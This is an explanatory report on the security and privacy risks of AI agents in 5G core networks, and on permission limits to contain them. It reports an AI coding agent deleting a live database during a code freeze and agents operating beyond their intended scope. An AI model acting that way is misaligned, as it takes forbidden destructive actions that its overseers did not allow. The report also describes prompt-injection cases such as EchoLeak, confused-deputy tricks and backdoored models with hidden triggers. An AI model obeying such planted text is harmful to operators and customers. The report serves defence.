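An AI component on the internal network may already have the foothold that these attackers need. It has the addresses of the functions it works with, holds valid certificates and tokens, and sends traffic that doesn't raise suspicion.

Read access offers less protection than it appears to, because permissions limit how a function responds to the AI component's token-bearing requests, but not which packets the component's server can send. In the bot-detecting loop, for example, NWDAF receives reports from the UPF but has only read access. If an attacker takes over NWDAF's server, and that server can also reach the UPF's PFCP port, the attacker can pretend to be an SMF and install the duplicate rule. A firewall that lets the reports through and blocks PFCP from every address except the SMF's would stop this, as would proper authentication on N4.

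What an attacker can do depends on how they compromised the component. Planted text can mislead a model into misusing its tools, but it can't produce forged PFCP messages if the model's only tool is a database query. If the model can run arbitrary commands or write and execute code, planted text could lead it to send any packets its server can send. An attacker who controls the server itself, perhaps through a malicious software update, can send those packets regardless of what the model does.

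A compromised component with execute access does not need to exploit a flaw to divert traffic. It can use its own valid credentials to request the diversion from the SMF or the routing controller, and the request will pass the identity checks.

### What encryption still protects

Most websites and apps encrypt their connections with TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser. An attacker who diverts such a connection can't read the content, and the phone will detect any attempt to alter it. To pose as a bank's server, the attacker would need a certificate for the bank's name that the phone accepts. End-to-end encrypted messages have the same protection, even if the attacker diverts them through the messaging company's own network.

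BGP diversions can weaken the certificate system. Before issuing a certificate, an authority commonly connects to the website's address to check that the applicant controls it. An attacker who diverts traffic for that address may be able to answer the check and obtain a genuine certificate. Authorities now repeat the check from several places on the internet, so a diversion that affects only one region is less likely to succeed.

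Encryption on the radio link does not protect traffic in the core, because it ends at the base station. Ordinary phone calls and text messages usually have no end-to-end encryption, so someone with access to the right part of the core can often hear or read them. Even with TLS, the attacker sees which addresses a phone contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges. Encryption also cannot ensure that a packet arrives if the network sends it elsewhere.

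## How AI access can expose customer communications

An attacker who controls an AI system with read access may be able to read customers' data without diverting any traffic, because the system or the database behind it already holds copies. Reading them causes no outage and changes no routes, so the operator may not notice for a long time.

### What a core network holds

The most sensitive identity data in a core network are the secret keys that the operator shares with its SIM cards. Anyone with a copy of a key can impersonate that SIM card. They can also decrypt radio traffic they recorded earlier, if the recording includes the phone's authentication exchange. The core also stores identifiers such as the customer's phone number, the SIM card's permanent subscriber number and the phone's serial number.

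Two cases in South Korea suggest that leaking authentication keys is more serious than leaking customer identifiers alone. SK Telecom leaked SIM data, including authentication keys, for more than 23 million customers, and Financial News' *SKT Security, Frustratingly Lax* (2025) reported a record fine of 134.8 billion won. In July 2026, the country's privacy regulator also sanctioned KT, a rival operator that had exposed the identifiers of 16,647 customers but no keys (PIPC, 2026). *'개인정보 유출' SKT 1348억, KT 540억* (안, 2026) reports that the regulator placed KT's violation one grade lower than SK Telecom's, partly because no keys were exposed.

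Attackers can still do damage by combining identifiers with other data. The KT attackers got phones to connect to a rogue miniature base station and intercepted the phones' identifiers. According to *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억* (안, 2026), they then added names and birth dates from elsewhere, requested mobile payments, and intercepted the texts and automated calls that carried the confirmation codes. They took about 240 million won from 368 people.

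Location data is also in demand. The AMF stores the approximate area of an idle phone and the exact cell of an active one. The Financial Times (2026) reported repeated attempts to locate US personnel through Middle Eastern mobile networks before and during the early days of the Iran war. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* describes similar tracking, which can go undetected for years, by suspected surveillance companies. Both involved signalling requests between operators, not AI.

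The core also produces communications metadata, carries message and call content, and contains the lawful interception system. For each category, the table shows what AI systems need and how they may receive more than that.

| Data | What optimisation, maintenance and fault detection need | How an AI system may receive more |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | At most a temporary label that links one phone's events | Log entries often include the subscriber's permanent number |
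| Secret keys | Nothing | An account with broad database rights can reach them |
| Location | Phones per area; the cell where a fault occurred | Registration records follow each phone all day |
| Metadata | Traffic totals; times and error codes of failed sessions | Flow reports and charging records list every contact |
| Content | Almost never anything | Engineers capture packets to investigate a fault and keep the files |
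| Interception records | Nothing | Administrators share accounts between systems |

An AI system can do most optimisation using only figures about equipment. *AgentxGCore* (Santana and Dias, 2026) describes an experimental agent that can plan how many gateways a mobile core should run. Its inputs include the traffic volume of data sessions, the number of active sessions on a gateway, and processor and memory use. The agent could do this without data that identifies customers. Maintenance needs even less data, mainly software versions, alarms and hardware condition.

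Some analytics need individual data. A model that predicts a phone's next base station has to track the phone, and the bot detector described earlier needs a record of which addresses each phone contacts. An operator can justify these inputs only for those models.

Interception records need extra care because an AI system might identify targets without access to the interception system. When a user plane function (UPF) copies a target's packets, it sends out more data than its ordinary sessions account for. Detailed counters could reveal the extra traffic unless the operator excludes the copies from its telemetry.

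### What Salt Typhoon took

The intrusions known as Salt Typhoon show how much spies value this data, although they targeted ordinary network equipment, not AI systems. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) said on 13 November that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information covered by court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

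ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says Salt Typhoon gained access to metadata, live calls and the systems used for lawful interception, and notes that Chinese officials deny the allegations. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine US providers and targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

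In NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), security agencies from 13 countries described how Chinese state-sponsored attackers broke into networks. The attackers mostly exploited publicly known flaws that already had fixes, and the agencies had not seen them use previously unknown ones. On compromised routers, the attackers sometimes changed routes or switched on traffic mirroring, a maintenance feature that copies packets to another destination. The agencies concluded that data stolen this way could help Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world.

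Where they could, the attackers also used the credentials of automation tools, such as software that logs in to routers to archive their configurations, to find and enter more equipment. An AI agent that collects configurations through the OSS needs much the same credentials. The agencies still regard the attackers' first point of entry as a major gap in their knowledge, so nobody can say how often the intrusions depended on automation accounts.

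### Too much data in one store

A core network spreads its records over many functions. The AMF holds a phone's location, the SMF holds its data sessions, and the charging system holds its calls, so an intruder in any one of them sees only part of a customer's data. An analytics store combines these records so that a model can find links between faults. It also joins them with a common identifier, so an intruder doesn't have to match them.

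Evidence for this risk comes from a breach that did not involve an AI system. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records from its workspace on an outside cloud platform. The records covered nearly all of its mobile customers, mostly over six months of 2022, and some records identified the cell sites used. The hackers did not need to enter the core network because AT&T had already moved the data out of it.

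A data store built for AI could reveal even more if it also includes customers' complaints, and operators that use AI agents face pressure to add such text. An operator can reduce the risk by keeping separate stores for separate tasks, although it will then miss some connections between them.

### Agents that query too broadly

An AI agent writes many of its own queries. If an engineer asks why calls are failing in a district, the agent may request every call record for that district, because a broad query is the easiest way to include the relevant ones. The database returns the records because the agent is using a valid account.

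An agent can also give employees data that they could not look up themselves. Suppose a help-desk worker is allowed to see a customer's tariff but not their location, while the agent's account can read both. If the agent queries the database under its own account, the database checks the agent's permissions, not the worker's. The worker can then obtain the location by asking the agent an innocent-sounding question about coverage.

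Planted text could trigger the same kind of query. In the NetInjectBench experiments, it led agents to retrieve the network's layout, but these were laboratory tests without customer records. An agent that can look up customer records would probably be vulnerable to the same attack, but no operator appears to have reported a case.

### Data sent to tools and model providers

An AI agent can expose customer data in the text it sends to a tool. For example, an agent that looks up an error on an outside website might paste in the whole log entry, including a phone number. An attacker can also cause a leak deliberately. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack on the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to put internal data into the address of an image. The user's software would then send that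 data to the attacker's server when it requested the image.

Researchers showed that EchoLeak worked on a real product, but Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected. For telecom agents, the evidence is still limited to laboratory tests such as *LogJack*, in which some planted commands would have sent data to an outsider.

An external model provider receives everything in the prompt, even when no attack occurs. Santana and Dias tested their agent with Gemini and GPT models. If a provider runs such a model on its own servers, it learns the load on the operator's gateways, which is commercially sensitive but reveals little about any one customer. A prompt that contains a complaint and the caller's recent movements reveals more about that customer. The operator's contract with the provider determines how long the provider keeps the text and whether its staff may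 read it.

Some consumer services already send customers' communications to other companies. The South Korean mobile operator LG Uplus offers an AI call assistant, ixi-O. Asia Business Daily's *On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure* found in the privacy policy that LG Uplus had transferred full call transcripts and summaries to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft to improve the service, with a retention period of 18 months. LG Uplus had disclosed these transfers, and there is no report that any of the three providers leaked the data. But the transfers meant that four companies, rather than one, might be able to read a customer's transcripts.

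### Copies in prompts, logs and backups

A record that enters a prompt can also end up in the agent's memory, the operator's audit log, the provider's logs, and the examples engineers use to test the next version. These copies remain if the operator deletes the original record. AgentxGCore keeps only a limited window of recent actions and network states in memory to keep prompts short, but this also limits what a later prompt can reveal.

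In December 2025, LG Uplus exposed some customers' call summaries to other users of its ixi-O app. A worker had misconfigured a cache, a temporary store for frequently used data, while improving the app. From 8 p.m. on 2 December until 10:59 the next morning, people who had just installed or reinstalled the app could see other customers' data. Asia Business Daily reported that 101 users could see summaries of calls made by 36 customers, along with the times of the calls and the numbers called, though Total Telecom reported that only fragments of the numbers were visible. According to Bizhankook, the company learned of the problem when someone reported seeing summaries of other people's calls.

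A cache error at LG Uplus exposed summaries of customers' calls. No one attacked the service, and the language model worked as intended. A conventional app could have had the same error, but the AI service had created the summaries that leaked. A normal phone call leaves a charging record with a number, a time and a duration. Each of these calls also left a readable summary of what people said, which LG Uplus kept on its servers for six months so that customers could recover it after reinstalling the app.

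LG Uplus had promoted ixi-O as a service that runs on the phone. According to Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus*, the company later explained that the phone transcribes the speech and checks for fraud, but a server writes the summary and then immediately deletes the transcript. This seems inconsistent with the 18-month retention period in the privacy policy, unless the transcripts kept longer came from customers who had agreed to a separate use.

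Retention has since grown. *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집* (박, 2026) reported in August 2026 that LG Uplus had begun to collect original call recordings for training, with customers' consent, and to keep them on servers in Korea for 18 months. The stated reason is valid, because software that detects synthetic voices has to learn from audio, which transcripts don't contain. Everyone on the call must normally consent, but one person's consent is enough if the app detected fraud and a user reported the call. Deleting the app does not withdraw consent.

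### Personal data in trained models

A model can retain parts of its training data. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular person's record was in that data, and an extraction attack recovers the record itself. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They generated large amounts of text with the model, selected the passages to which it assigned unusually high probability, and checked them against the training data. Some of the recovered material had appeared in only one document.

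An operator that trains a model on old tickets or call transcripts takes the same kind of risk. A supplier or partner that receives only a trained NWDAF model might still recover some of the training data. A small forecasting model trained on hourly totals can leak far less than a language model trained on tickets.

The only evidence that attackers can extract customer data from a trained telecom model comes from the laboratory, and an attacker who could steal the original database would find that easier. Operators still have reason to avoid training models on customer records, because they can delete a customer's row from a database but cannot easily remove what a model has learned from it. Giving the model individual records only when a task requires them keeps deletion possible.

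### One complaint about dropped calls

Data minimisation means collecting and sharing only what a task requires. Korea's three mobile operators have promised something close to it. 박 (2026), in *통신 3사 CEO, 보안사고 예방 직접 챙긴다*, reports that they will consider privacy from the planning stage of new services, including AI services.

Suppose a customer complains that three calls dropped on the way home on Tuesday, between 6 and 6:30 p.m. The operator assigns the complaint to an AI agent with read access. The table compares the fields the agent needs with those it would find in a full record assembled from the operator's systems.

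| | Needed for this complaint | In a full subscriber record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A random case number | Name, address, date of birth, phone number, permanent subscriber number |
| Period | Tuesday, 6 to 6:30 p.m. | Several months |
| Location | Cells used during the three calls | Every cell the phone has used |
| Calls | Start, duration, signal strength and error code of the three calls | Every call, with the numbers of both parties |
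| Device | Model and software version | Also the serial number |
| Subscription | Whether calls over 4G and 5G are enabled | Also tariff, payments and past complaints |
| Keys and content | None | Secret key; stored messages or call summaries, if any |

If the operator keeps 90 days of records and the phone generates 150 location events a day, the full history contains 13,500 events. The three calls might account for 12 of them, or less than 0.1%.

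The 12 events show that all three calls failed as the phone moved from one cell to its neighbour. The agent next has to check whether other customers have the same problem, and totals are enough for that. Suppose 41 of 900 calls failed at that boundary during the week, against a normal rate of 0.5%. The fault is then almost certainly in the network, probably in the settings for moving calls between the two cells, and the agent has found it without identifying any other customer.

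Other complaints require more data. If calls failed only when the customer rang people on one rival network, the agent would need the name of the network for each call, but still not the numbers. If the totals looked normal, it might have to check the customer's subscription or a longer period. An operator can start with a narrow set of fields and require a reason for each addition. This is slower than giving the agent the full record, and the agent will sometimes miss an unexpected cause because it lacks the relevant field.

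Even the narrow set is personal because it contains part of the customer's route home. Anyone who knows who made the complaint can link that route to the customer.

### Pseudonyms and location traces

An operator can replace each customer's identifier with a pseudonym, so that an AI system can link events from one phone without knowing whose it is. Plain hashing, a calculation that always turns the same number into the same string, is a weak way to make pseudonyms from Korean mobile numbers. These numbers consist of 010 and eight more digits, so an ordinary computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and find the match. The operator has to add a secret to the calculation or assign random labels, and keep the secret or the list linking labels to customers away from the AI system.

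A well-made label still does little to hide a long location trace. Take a million subscribers, and suppose that 2,000 of them spend the night in a given cell and 2,000 spend the working day in another. If the two were unrelated, the expected number who do both would be

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 0.002 = 4.

A third place that 2,000 people visit lowers the expected number to 0.008. Neighbours often work in the same district, so the real numbers are higher, but a few places still narrow the search quickly.

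In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave times to the hour and locations to the nearest antenna. Four random points, each a time and place, were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the times and locations less precise reduced that share only slowly. Someone would need to learn the four points from another source, but a few dated photographs or card payments could supply them. The rest of the records would then reveal where else the person went.

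The best remedy is to change the labels often. If each complaint gets a new label, the agent can still investigate dropped calls but cannot link two complaints into a longer history. The bot detector needs a label to last only minutes. A movement forecast would not work with frequent changes, because it has to recognise the same phone from one day to the next. That is a good reason to keep such forecasts in a separate system that no general-purpose agent can query.

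### Aggregation

Totals protect customers better than pseudonyms do, and they are enough for forecasting load or choosing between two routes. But a total can reveal information about one customer when the group is small. For example, the total for a rural cell at three in the morning may cover only one phone. Comparing totals can also reveal this information. If one query counts 41 failed calls at a site and a second, which excludes a certain customer, counts 40, that customer had a failed call there.

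Larger totals can still expose individuals' movements. Fengli Xu and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had recovered individual paths using only the number of phones in each area over time. Between 73% and 91% of the recovered locations were correct. People mostly stay in place at night, move short distances between counts, and repeat their routines, so software can work out which changes in the totals belong to the same person.

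Differential privacy offers a measurable limit. The system adds random noise to each answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one person's data were absent. Formally, for any set of possible answers S and any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person,

Pr[answer(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If each customer can add at most one to a count, adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε satisfies the rule. With ε = 0.5, one person's data can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1.65, and the typical error is about three. An error of that size hardly matters for a count of 900 calls, but it makes a count of four useless. The protection also weakens with each answer. Ten such answers about the same people have a combined ε of 5, which raises the maximum factor to 148. An agent that asks dozens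 of follow-up questions would reach a strict limit on the combined ε within one investigation.

### Local models

Running the model on the operator's own servers keeps prompts out of an external provider's logs and away from its staff, but it doesn't reduce the risks from the analytics store or the agent's permissions. The Salt Typhoon attackers stole data from inside operators' networks, where a local model and its logs would also be.

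Running the model on the customer's phone can remove the need to send call transcripts to a server for summarising. After the ixi-O leak, LG Uplus announced tests of a small language model that would write call summaries on the phone. But the leaked data came from summaries that the company stored so that customers could restore them after reinstalling the app. If LG Uplus kept that backup, the same cache error could expose the same data, unless the phone encrypted each summary with a key that the company did not have.

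Improving on-device AI may also require collecting more data centrally. LG Uplus cited improving its on-device AI as a reason for collecting call recordings on its servers. Customers whose phones do the processing may therefore still have recordings stored centrally, though in this case they chose to contribute them.

### Query limits

Software between the agent and the database can restrict each query to one open case, a short period and an approved list of fields. It can also limit how many customers' records the agent can read each day. If an agent that handles 500 complaints a day were limited to 500 customers a day, an attacker who controlled it would need about 126 years to copy the records of 23 million customers.

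A daily limit on the AI agent's queries is a strong protection against bulk theft, but it doesn't protect a politician or journalist whom a spy wants to follow, since one query is enough. Linking every query to an open complaint helps, but an outsider might file a complaint in the target's name. If the agent replied that calls had dropped near a particular station at 6:15, the outsider would learn where the target was at that time. The operator can prevent this by verifying who complained and leaving places and times out of the reply.

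Limits on an AI agent's access to customer records must also avoid revealing whom the authorities are monitoring. If the software refused only queries about interception targets, an attacker could identify the targets by seeing which queries failed. The software should treat targets' ordinary records like everyone else's, and the agent should have no access to the interception system.

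## Limiting what AI systems can reach

Query limits protect customer records, but an AI system's account may also reach routers, controllers and network functions. Such an account gives the system access similar to a senior engineer's, but the system works around the clock and can send hundreds of commands before anyone checks them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes on its security blog that agents' speed and scale make excess permissions more dangerous. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* calls agents the new "insiders" and recommends including them in company programmes that guard against dishonest or careless staff.

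An operator that treats an AI system as a privileged account can ask what a competent intruder could do with the same permissions, then remove any permissions the task does not require. The operator does not have to predict how the model will fail to do this.

### How an intruder gains an AI system's permissions

An AI system proves its identity with a password, key or token, and anyone who copies that credential can often act in its place. The Salt Typhoon attackers moved between routers partly by using the credentials of automation tools. Leaked credentials have also let AI agents operate far beyond their intended scope, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). The post introduces a list of ten risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

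An attacker who compromises a supplier does not need to steal a credential, because the operator installs the hostile update itself. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* describes how an attacker used a proposed code change to put data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension, which reached nearly a million developers. Amazon said an error in the code kept the instructions from running. In a telecom network, a hostile update would run with whatever permissions the operator had given the AI system.

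The attacker may also tamper with the model. A tampered model can behave normally until a particular input appears, such as a certain device name, so ordinary tests may miss the change. A digital signature confirms that the operator is running the file the supplier released, but it does not reveal tampering from before the supplier signed it. The possible damage depends on the model's job. A tampered fault detector can hide faults or report false ones, while a tampered language model can call every tool its agent has.

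Tools are harder to control because an agent may load them while it runs. The tools it uses may therefore differ from those the operator tested, even if nobody has updated the agent. Ericsson repeats OWASP's advice to sign prompts and tool definitions and to keep an inventory of software and AI components.

An outsider can also trick a legitimate agent into misusing its own permissions, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* gives the example of an invoice-processing agent tricked into emailing sensitive documents to an outsider. In a telecom network, a contractor who can open tickets but cannot change routes might write a ticket that persuades an agent to change one. Every identity check would succeed because the request comes from the agent.

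Sotiropoulos and colleagues also cite an exploit of the software that connects agents to the code-hosting service GitHub. In the 2025 demonstration, researchers planted text in a public project, and an agent that read it copied data from the owner's private projects. The agent's credential gave it access to both the public and private projects. A credential limited to the public project would have prevented the theft, even though the planted text had misled the model.

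### Limits on the account

Each agent needs its own identity. Many agents inherit the credentials of a person or a shared system, which makes it hard to tell who did what, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. If three agents and a script share one account, the logs show one name for all four, and blocking a compromised agent also stops the other three. When an agent works for an employee, its requests should carry both identities, and the database should return only what both may see. A help-desk worker who isn't allowed to see customers' locations could then no longer look them up through an agent. This does not help when an agent works on its own initiative, because there are no employee permissions to check against the agent's.

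Short-lived credentials are less useful to a thief. Rakuten Symphony's *Applying zero-trust principles to the new network perimeter*, a newsletter from a telecom software supplier, suggests new credentials for every task. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, while a permanent password works until someone notices the theft. Expiry helps most when someone finds an old credential in a log or backup. It does little against an intruder who controls the agent's server and can request new tokens, or against damage that spreads within seconds, as the 2019 route leak did.

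Separate read and execute accounts keep an agent from changing anything while it reads logs and tickets, where planted text could mislead it. They also enforce instructions not to make changes. Cycode describes a coding agent that deleted a live database during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. Without write access, the agent could not have deleted the database. The separation does little if the agent can switch accounts freely, so a separate program should hold the execute credential and accept only requests in a fixed format.

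That program can then compare each request with a list of permitted commands and values. The list might allow an agent to restart any of four named functions, or to set the weight of a particular link to between 10 and 25. A list of forbidden commands is weaker, because routers accept thousands of commands and often offer several ways to get the same result. If the list bans changes to link weights but not to static routes, an agent can still divert the traffic. The agent must also have no general tool for running code that would let it bypass the program.

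Network segmentation limits which machines an AI system's server can contact. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes the usual outer defences of a 5G core: separation of the control plane from the user plane, firewalls, and a Network Exposure Function through which outside applications enter. These defences protect the edge of the core, but an AI component often sits behind them. *Cross-Service Token* reports that Telefónica's German operator and Boost Mobile, an American operator, have moved several core services to public clouds, which also moves part of the core's edge.

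Operators can place each AI system in its own network segment and block every connection that its task does not require. An agent that investigates faults may need to reach only the telemetry store, the program that checks its commands, and the server that runs its model. If an intruder takes over the agent's server, the firewall blocks forged PFCP messages to the UPF and direct connections to the internet. The intruder can still misuse the permitted connections, so the agent's account still needs limits.

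No AI system used for optimisation or maintenance needs access to lawful interception systems or subscribers' secret keys. Removing its database permissions is not enough, because backups, the cloud platform and administrators' accounts may still give it indirect access. An agent that can edit firewall rules or create accounts can give itself access to everything else, so operators should withhold those powers too. Security-cleared engineers then have to repair faults in the interception system without the agents' help. Repairs may take longer, but few people need this access and a leak would do serious harm.

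### Access tokens in the 5G core

The signed tokens that core functions present to each other already restrict what each can request. 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), the main security specification for 5G, bases them on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for access tokens. Suppose NWDAF, the analytics function, wants the AMF to report when phones register:

1. NWDAF connects to the NRF, the core's directory, and each checks the other's certificate.
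2. NWDAF requests a token. It gives its own identifier and type, the type of function it wants to call (an AMF) and the service it wants to use (event reports).
3. The NRF compares the identifier and type with NWDAF's certificate or stored profile, and checks whether NWDAF may use the service. If so, it signs a token that names the caller, the type of function that may accept it, the service and the expiry time.
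4. NWDAF sends the token to an AMF with its request, and the AMF checks the signature and these details before it responds.

The comparison in step 3 prevents an AI component from obtaining an SMF's tokens by claiming to be an SMF. In Release 18, the NRF "may" make this comparison, according to 3GPP's *13.4 Authorization of NF service access*. The January 2026 text of Release 19 requires it.

3GPP's draft *Study on best security practice for SBA* (2026) adds that when two functions communicate directly, the receiving function checks the caller named in the token against the caller's certificate. Someone who stole NWDAF's token would therefore also need its private key. If the request passes through a proxy, the receiving function authenticates the proxy, and a separate signed proof of the original caller is optional.

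These tokens suit functions with fixed jobs, but they are too coarse for agents that choose their own actions. In Release 15, the first version of 5G, a token could authorise only a whole service, according to a 3GPP change request. Later releases can optionally restrict a token to particular operations or data. For example, in iTecSpec's *6.1.8 Security*, a copy of part of the standard, the scope "nnrf-nfm" covers the NRF's management service, while "nnrf-nfm:nf-instances:read" covers reading the registered functions. An operation that requires specific authorisation needs both kinds of scope, according to iTecSpec's *6.7 Security Mechanisms*. An agent that takes an inventory of the core could therefore receive only these two scopes. But the broad scope alone is enough for any operation that requires no additional scope. 3GPP also makes tokens optional for the NRF's management service.

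A token for one SMF also generally works at every other SMF in the operator's network, unless it is restricted to particular SMFs, groups of SMFs or slices. An operator that wants to confine an agent to one region therefore has to request narrower tokens.

Even the narrowest token does not limit values or quantities. It can authorise an agent to end sessions, but it has no field for how many sessions the agent may end in an hour, or for the fault that justifies ending them. 3GPP also does not support revoking a token, and the caller may store and reuse it until it expires. An operator that suspects an agent has to block its connections or wait for the token to expire.

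Tokens also don't cover notifications, including those in the bot-detecting loop described earlier. The SMF needs a token to subscribe to NWDAF's predictions, but NWDAF doesn't need one to send the notification that makes the SMF disconnect a phone. The SMF can check the sender's certificate, but this confirms only that the prediction came from NWDAF. Tokens restrict who can receive predictions, but not what the SMF does with them.

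Network functions must support the tokens, but iTecSpec describes a case where local configuration determines whether they are used. *Cross-Service Token* compared three open-source 5G cores and found that only free5GC had implemented this form of access control.

3GPP's draft study initially concludes that restricting the privileges of tokens needs no further investigation, although an editor's note allows for further assessment. That conclusion is reasonable for a session management function (SMF), which makes the same kinds of request every day. For an AI agent, an operator can add a gateway that holds the core network's tokens and accepts only listed actions from the agent. The gateway can also enforce limits on quantities and values, which the tokens do not specify.

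The problem may move further into the core with 6G. ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* describes a design, discussed in May 2026, in which new agent-based functions receive goals from users or applications and call existing functions as tools. A token that authorises a whole service would then give a language model far more freedom than it gives a conventional function.

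### Permissions for three systems

The table applies these limits to a fault detector that monitors gateways, a maintenance planner that schedules repairs, and an optimiser for the two 100-gigabit paths from the earlier example. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Fault detector | Maintenance planner | Routing optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of access | Read | Read and propose | Read and execute |
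| Data | Load, error counts and alarms, without subscriber identifiers | Software versions, hardware condition, alarms and the maintenance calendar | Traffic counters and the state of both paths |
| Commands | None on the network; it can open tickets | Draft a restart, update or replacement | Ask the routing controller to move traffic |
| Limits on values | 20 tickets an hour | Work from 1 to 5 a.m.; one gateway per site at a time | 35 gigabits per second per move; 15 minutes between moves; no move that takes a path above 80% |
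| Scope | Gateways in one region | Core servers in the same region | Two paths from one gateway site |
| Expiry | One hour, with automatic renewal | Eight hours; unapproved drafts lapse after a day | Five minutes for the execute credential, which allows one move |

The fault detector runs continuously, so its credential has to renew automatically. An intruder who takes over its server can therefore keep reading the detector's data until the operator blocks the server's identity. That data would reveal how busy the gateways are but not who is using them. The intruder could also suppress real alarms or open false tickets, though the limit of 20 tickets an hour keeps false ones from overwhelming the engineers.

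An intruder who gained access to the maintenance planner could learn which servers run outdated software and use that to plan a later attack. The intruder couldn't exploit those flaws through the planner, which has no connection to the servers and gets its data from an inventory. The planner's drafts are a greater risk, because an intruder could add a 2 a.m. restart of a healthy gateway and it would look like routine work. If an engineer approved the restart, the rule of one gateway per site would limit the damage.

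The optimiser is the only one of the three that can change the network without a person's involvement. Its execute credential is valid for a single move. The service that issues the credentials enforces the 15-minute wait, because an intruder on the optimiser's server could switch off a limit that the optimiser enforced itself. The optimiser cannot add a third path or edit its own limits, and it has no access to the border routers, so a compromise could not cause a BGP leak.

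None of the three systems can query subscriber records or contact the interception system. If the operator later wants to find infected phones, it should create a separate system with its own identity instead of giving the fault detector's account access to subscriber data.

### NGMN's requirements and OWASP's least agency

In its August 2026 report, the NGMN Alliance argues that operators will let software run at autonomy level 4 only if they trust it as much as they would trust a skilled engineer. Its security requirements include most of the limits above. Each agent must have a provable identity, a narrow role and only the privileges its task requires. The operator should grant time-limited access only when the agent needs it, and no permission should remain once the activity ends.

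NGMN also wants an agent to break its goal into specific technical actions and prove that it is authorized to perform each one. This would prevent an agent with a broad goal, such as restoring service, from treating that goal as permission. A policy engine would sit between two sets of checks, one that examines incoming requests and another that looks for commands the model has invented before anything reaches live equipment.

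NGMN also asks operators to harden the platform that runs the agents, verify where models and frameworks come from, and test each agent in isolation before it joins the others. Monitoring software should be able to quarantine an agent that behaves strangely. An emergency stop must shut an agent down in an orderly way that protects the live network and saves the logs, because an abrupt stop could leave a change half finished.

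These requirements do not amount to a tested design. NGMN reports broad industry agreement on fine-grained access controls but finds that current frameworks do not define how to manage agents' identities across different parts of a network. An operator that buys agents from several suppliers may therefore have to connect several identity systems itself.

An NGMN proposal would give agents more access as they earn higher reputation scores for past behaviour, which could work against least privilege. A good record is some evidence of competence, but the score stays with the agent's identity, so an intruder who takes over a trusted agent inherits its reputation along with its credentials. A tampered model could also behave well for months before its trigger appears. NGMN itself warns that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a test it once passed. An operator that uses such scores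 would do well to reset them whenever the model or its tools change, and not to grant the most dangerous permissions automatically.

OWASP's principle of least agency, as Ericsson quotes it, extends least privilege by limiting an agent's autonomy as well as its permissions to the minimum required for its tasks. Two agents may both have permission to restart a gateway, but one that decides for itself when a restart is necessary has more agency than one that can do so only when an engineer asks. OWASP also advises against using an agent where the task does not need one. For example, the fault detector in the table can be an ordinary statistical model, which cannot follow instructions planted in a log.

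### Ericsson's cloud-hosted radio agents

Ericsson's *Accelerating autonomous network optimization*, written with staff from AWS, describes how the company says it applies such limits in a commercial service. It contains no independent security test. The service runs agents in Ericsson's part of the AWS cloud. A supervisor agent directs them to look for poorly performing radio cells, explain the likely cause and propose new settings.

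The agents connect to the radio equipment through a separate product, the Ericsson Intelligent Automation Platform, which the operator uses to decide which data they receive. Proposed changes return through the same platform, which applies the operator's policies and resolves conflicts when several applications try to change the same setting. The operator can let the system apply changes with or without human supervision. The platform is therefore a single control point for both data and commands, whatever the agents do in the cloud.

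Ericsson says that inside the cloud, a central service manages the agents' identities and access rules follow least privilege. High-risk actions such as configuration changes can require approval, and logs record the agents' decisions and use of tools. Ericsson also says that prompts and customers' data do not go to the companies that supply the language models.

The control point is a sound idea, but Ericsson makes both the agents and the platform that restricts them. An attacker who compromised Ericsson's software development might be able to alter both. Such an attack could affect many operators, since Ericsson says that more than 60 have deployed the AI models in the product. An operator could reduce its dependence on Ericsson by placing its own limits on commands between the platform and the network, though it would have to maintain them through every update.

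Ericsson lists three ways to keep operators' data separate: dedicated resources for each operator, separate structures within a shared database, and shared tables with rules that hide other operators' rows. It describes the data as isolated under all three, but they fail in different ways. A single faulty rule in a shared table could show one operator another's data, much as a faulty cache exposed call summaries at LG Uplus. Dedicated resources make such a mistake less likely but cost more.

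The service currently handles radio data, and the two companies envisage combining that data with data from the transport and core networks. An operator that agreed would need to review the permissions again, because controls that are adequate for one radio cell's settings may be too weak for a function that serves a whole region.

### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions make agents less useful for the faults that operators most want them to solve. Suppose customers in one district lose their video calls, and the cause is a core setting that matters only when a certain radio feature is active. An agent that can see only the radio network or only the core finds nothing wrong. The NGMN Alliance presents coordination across such domains as a main reason for using agents.

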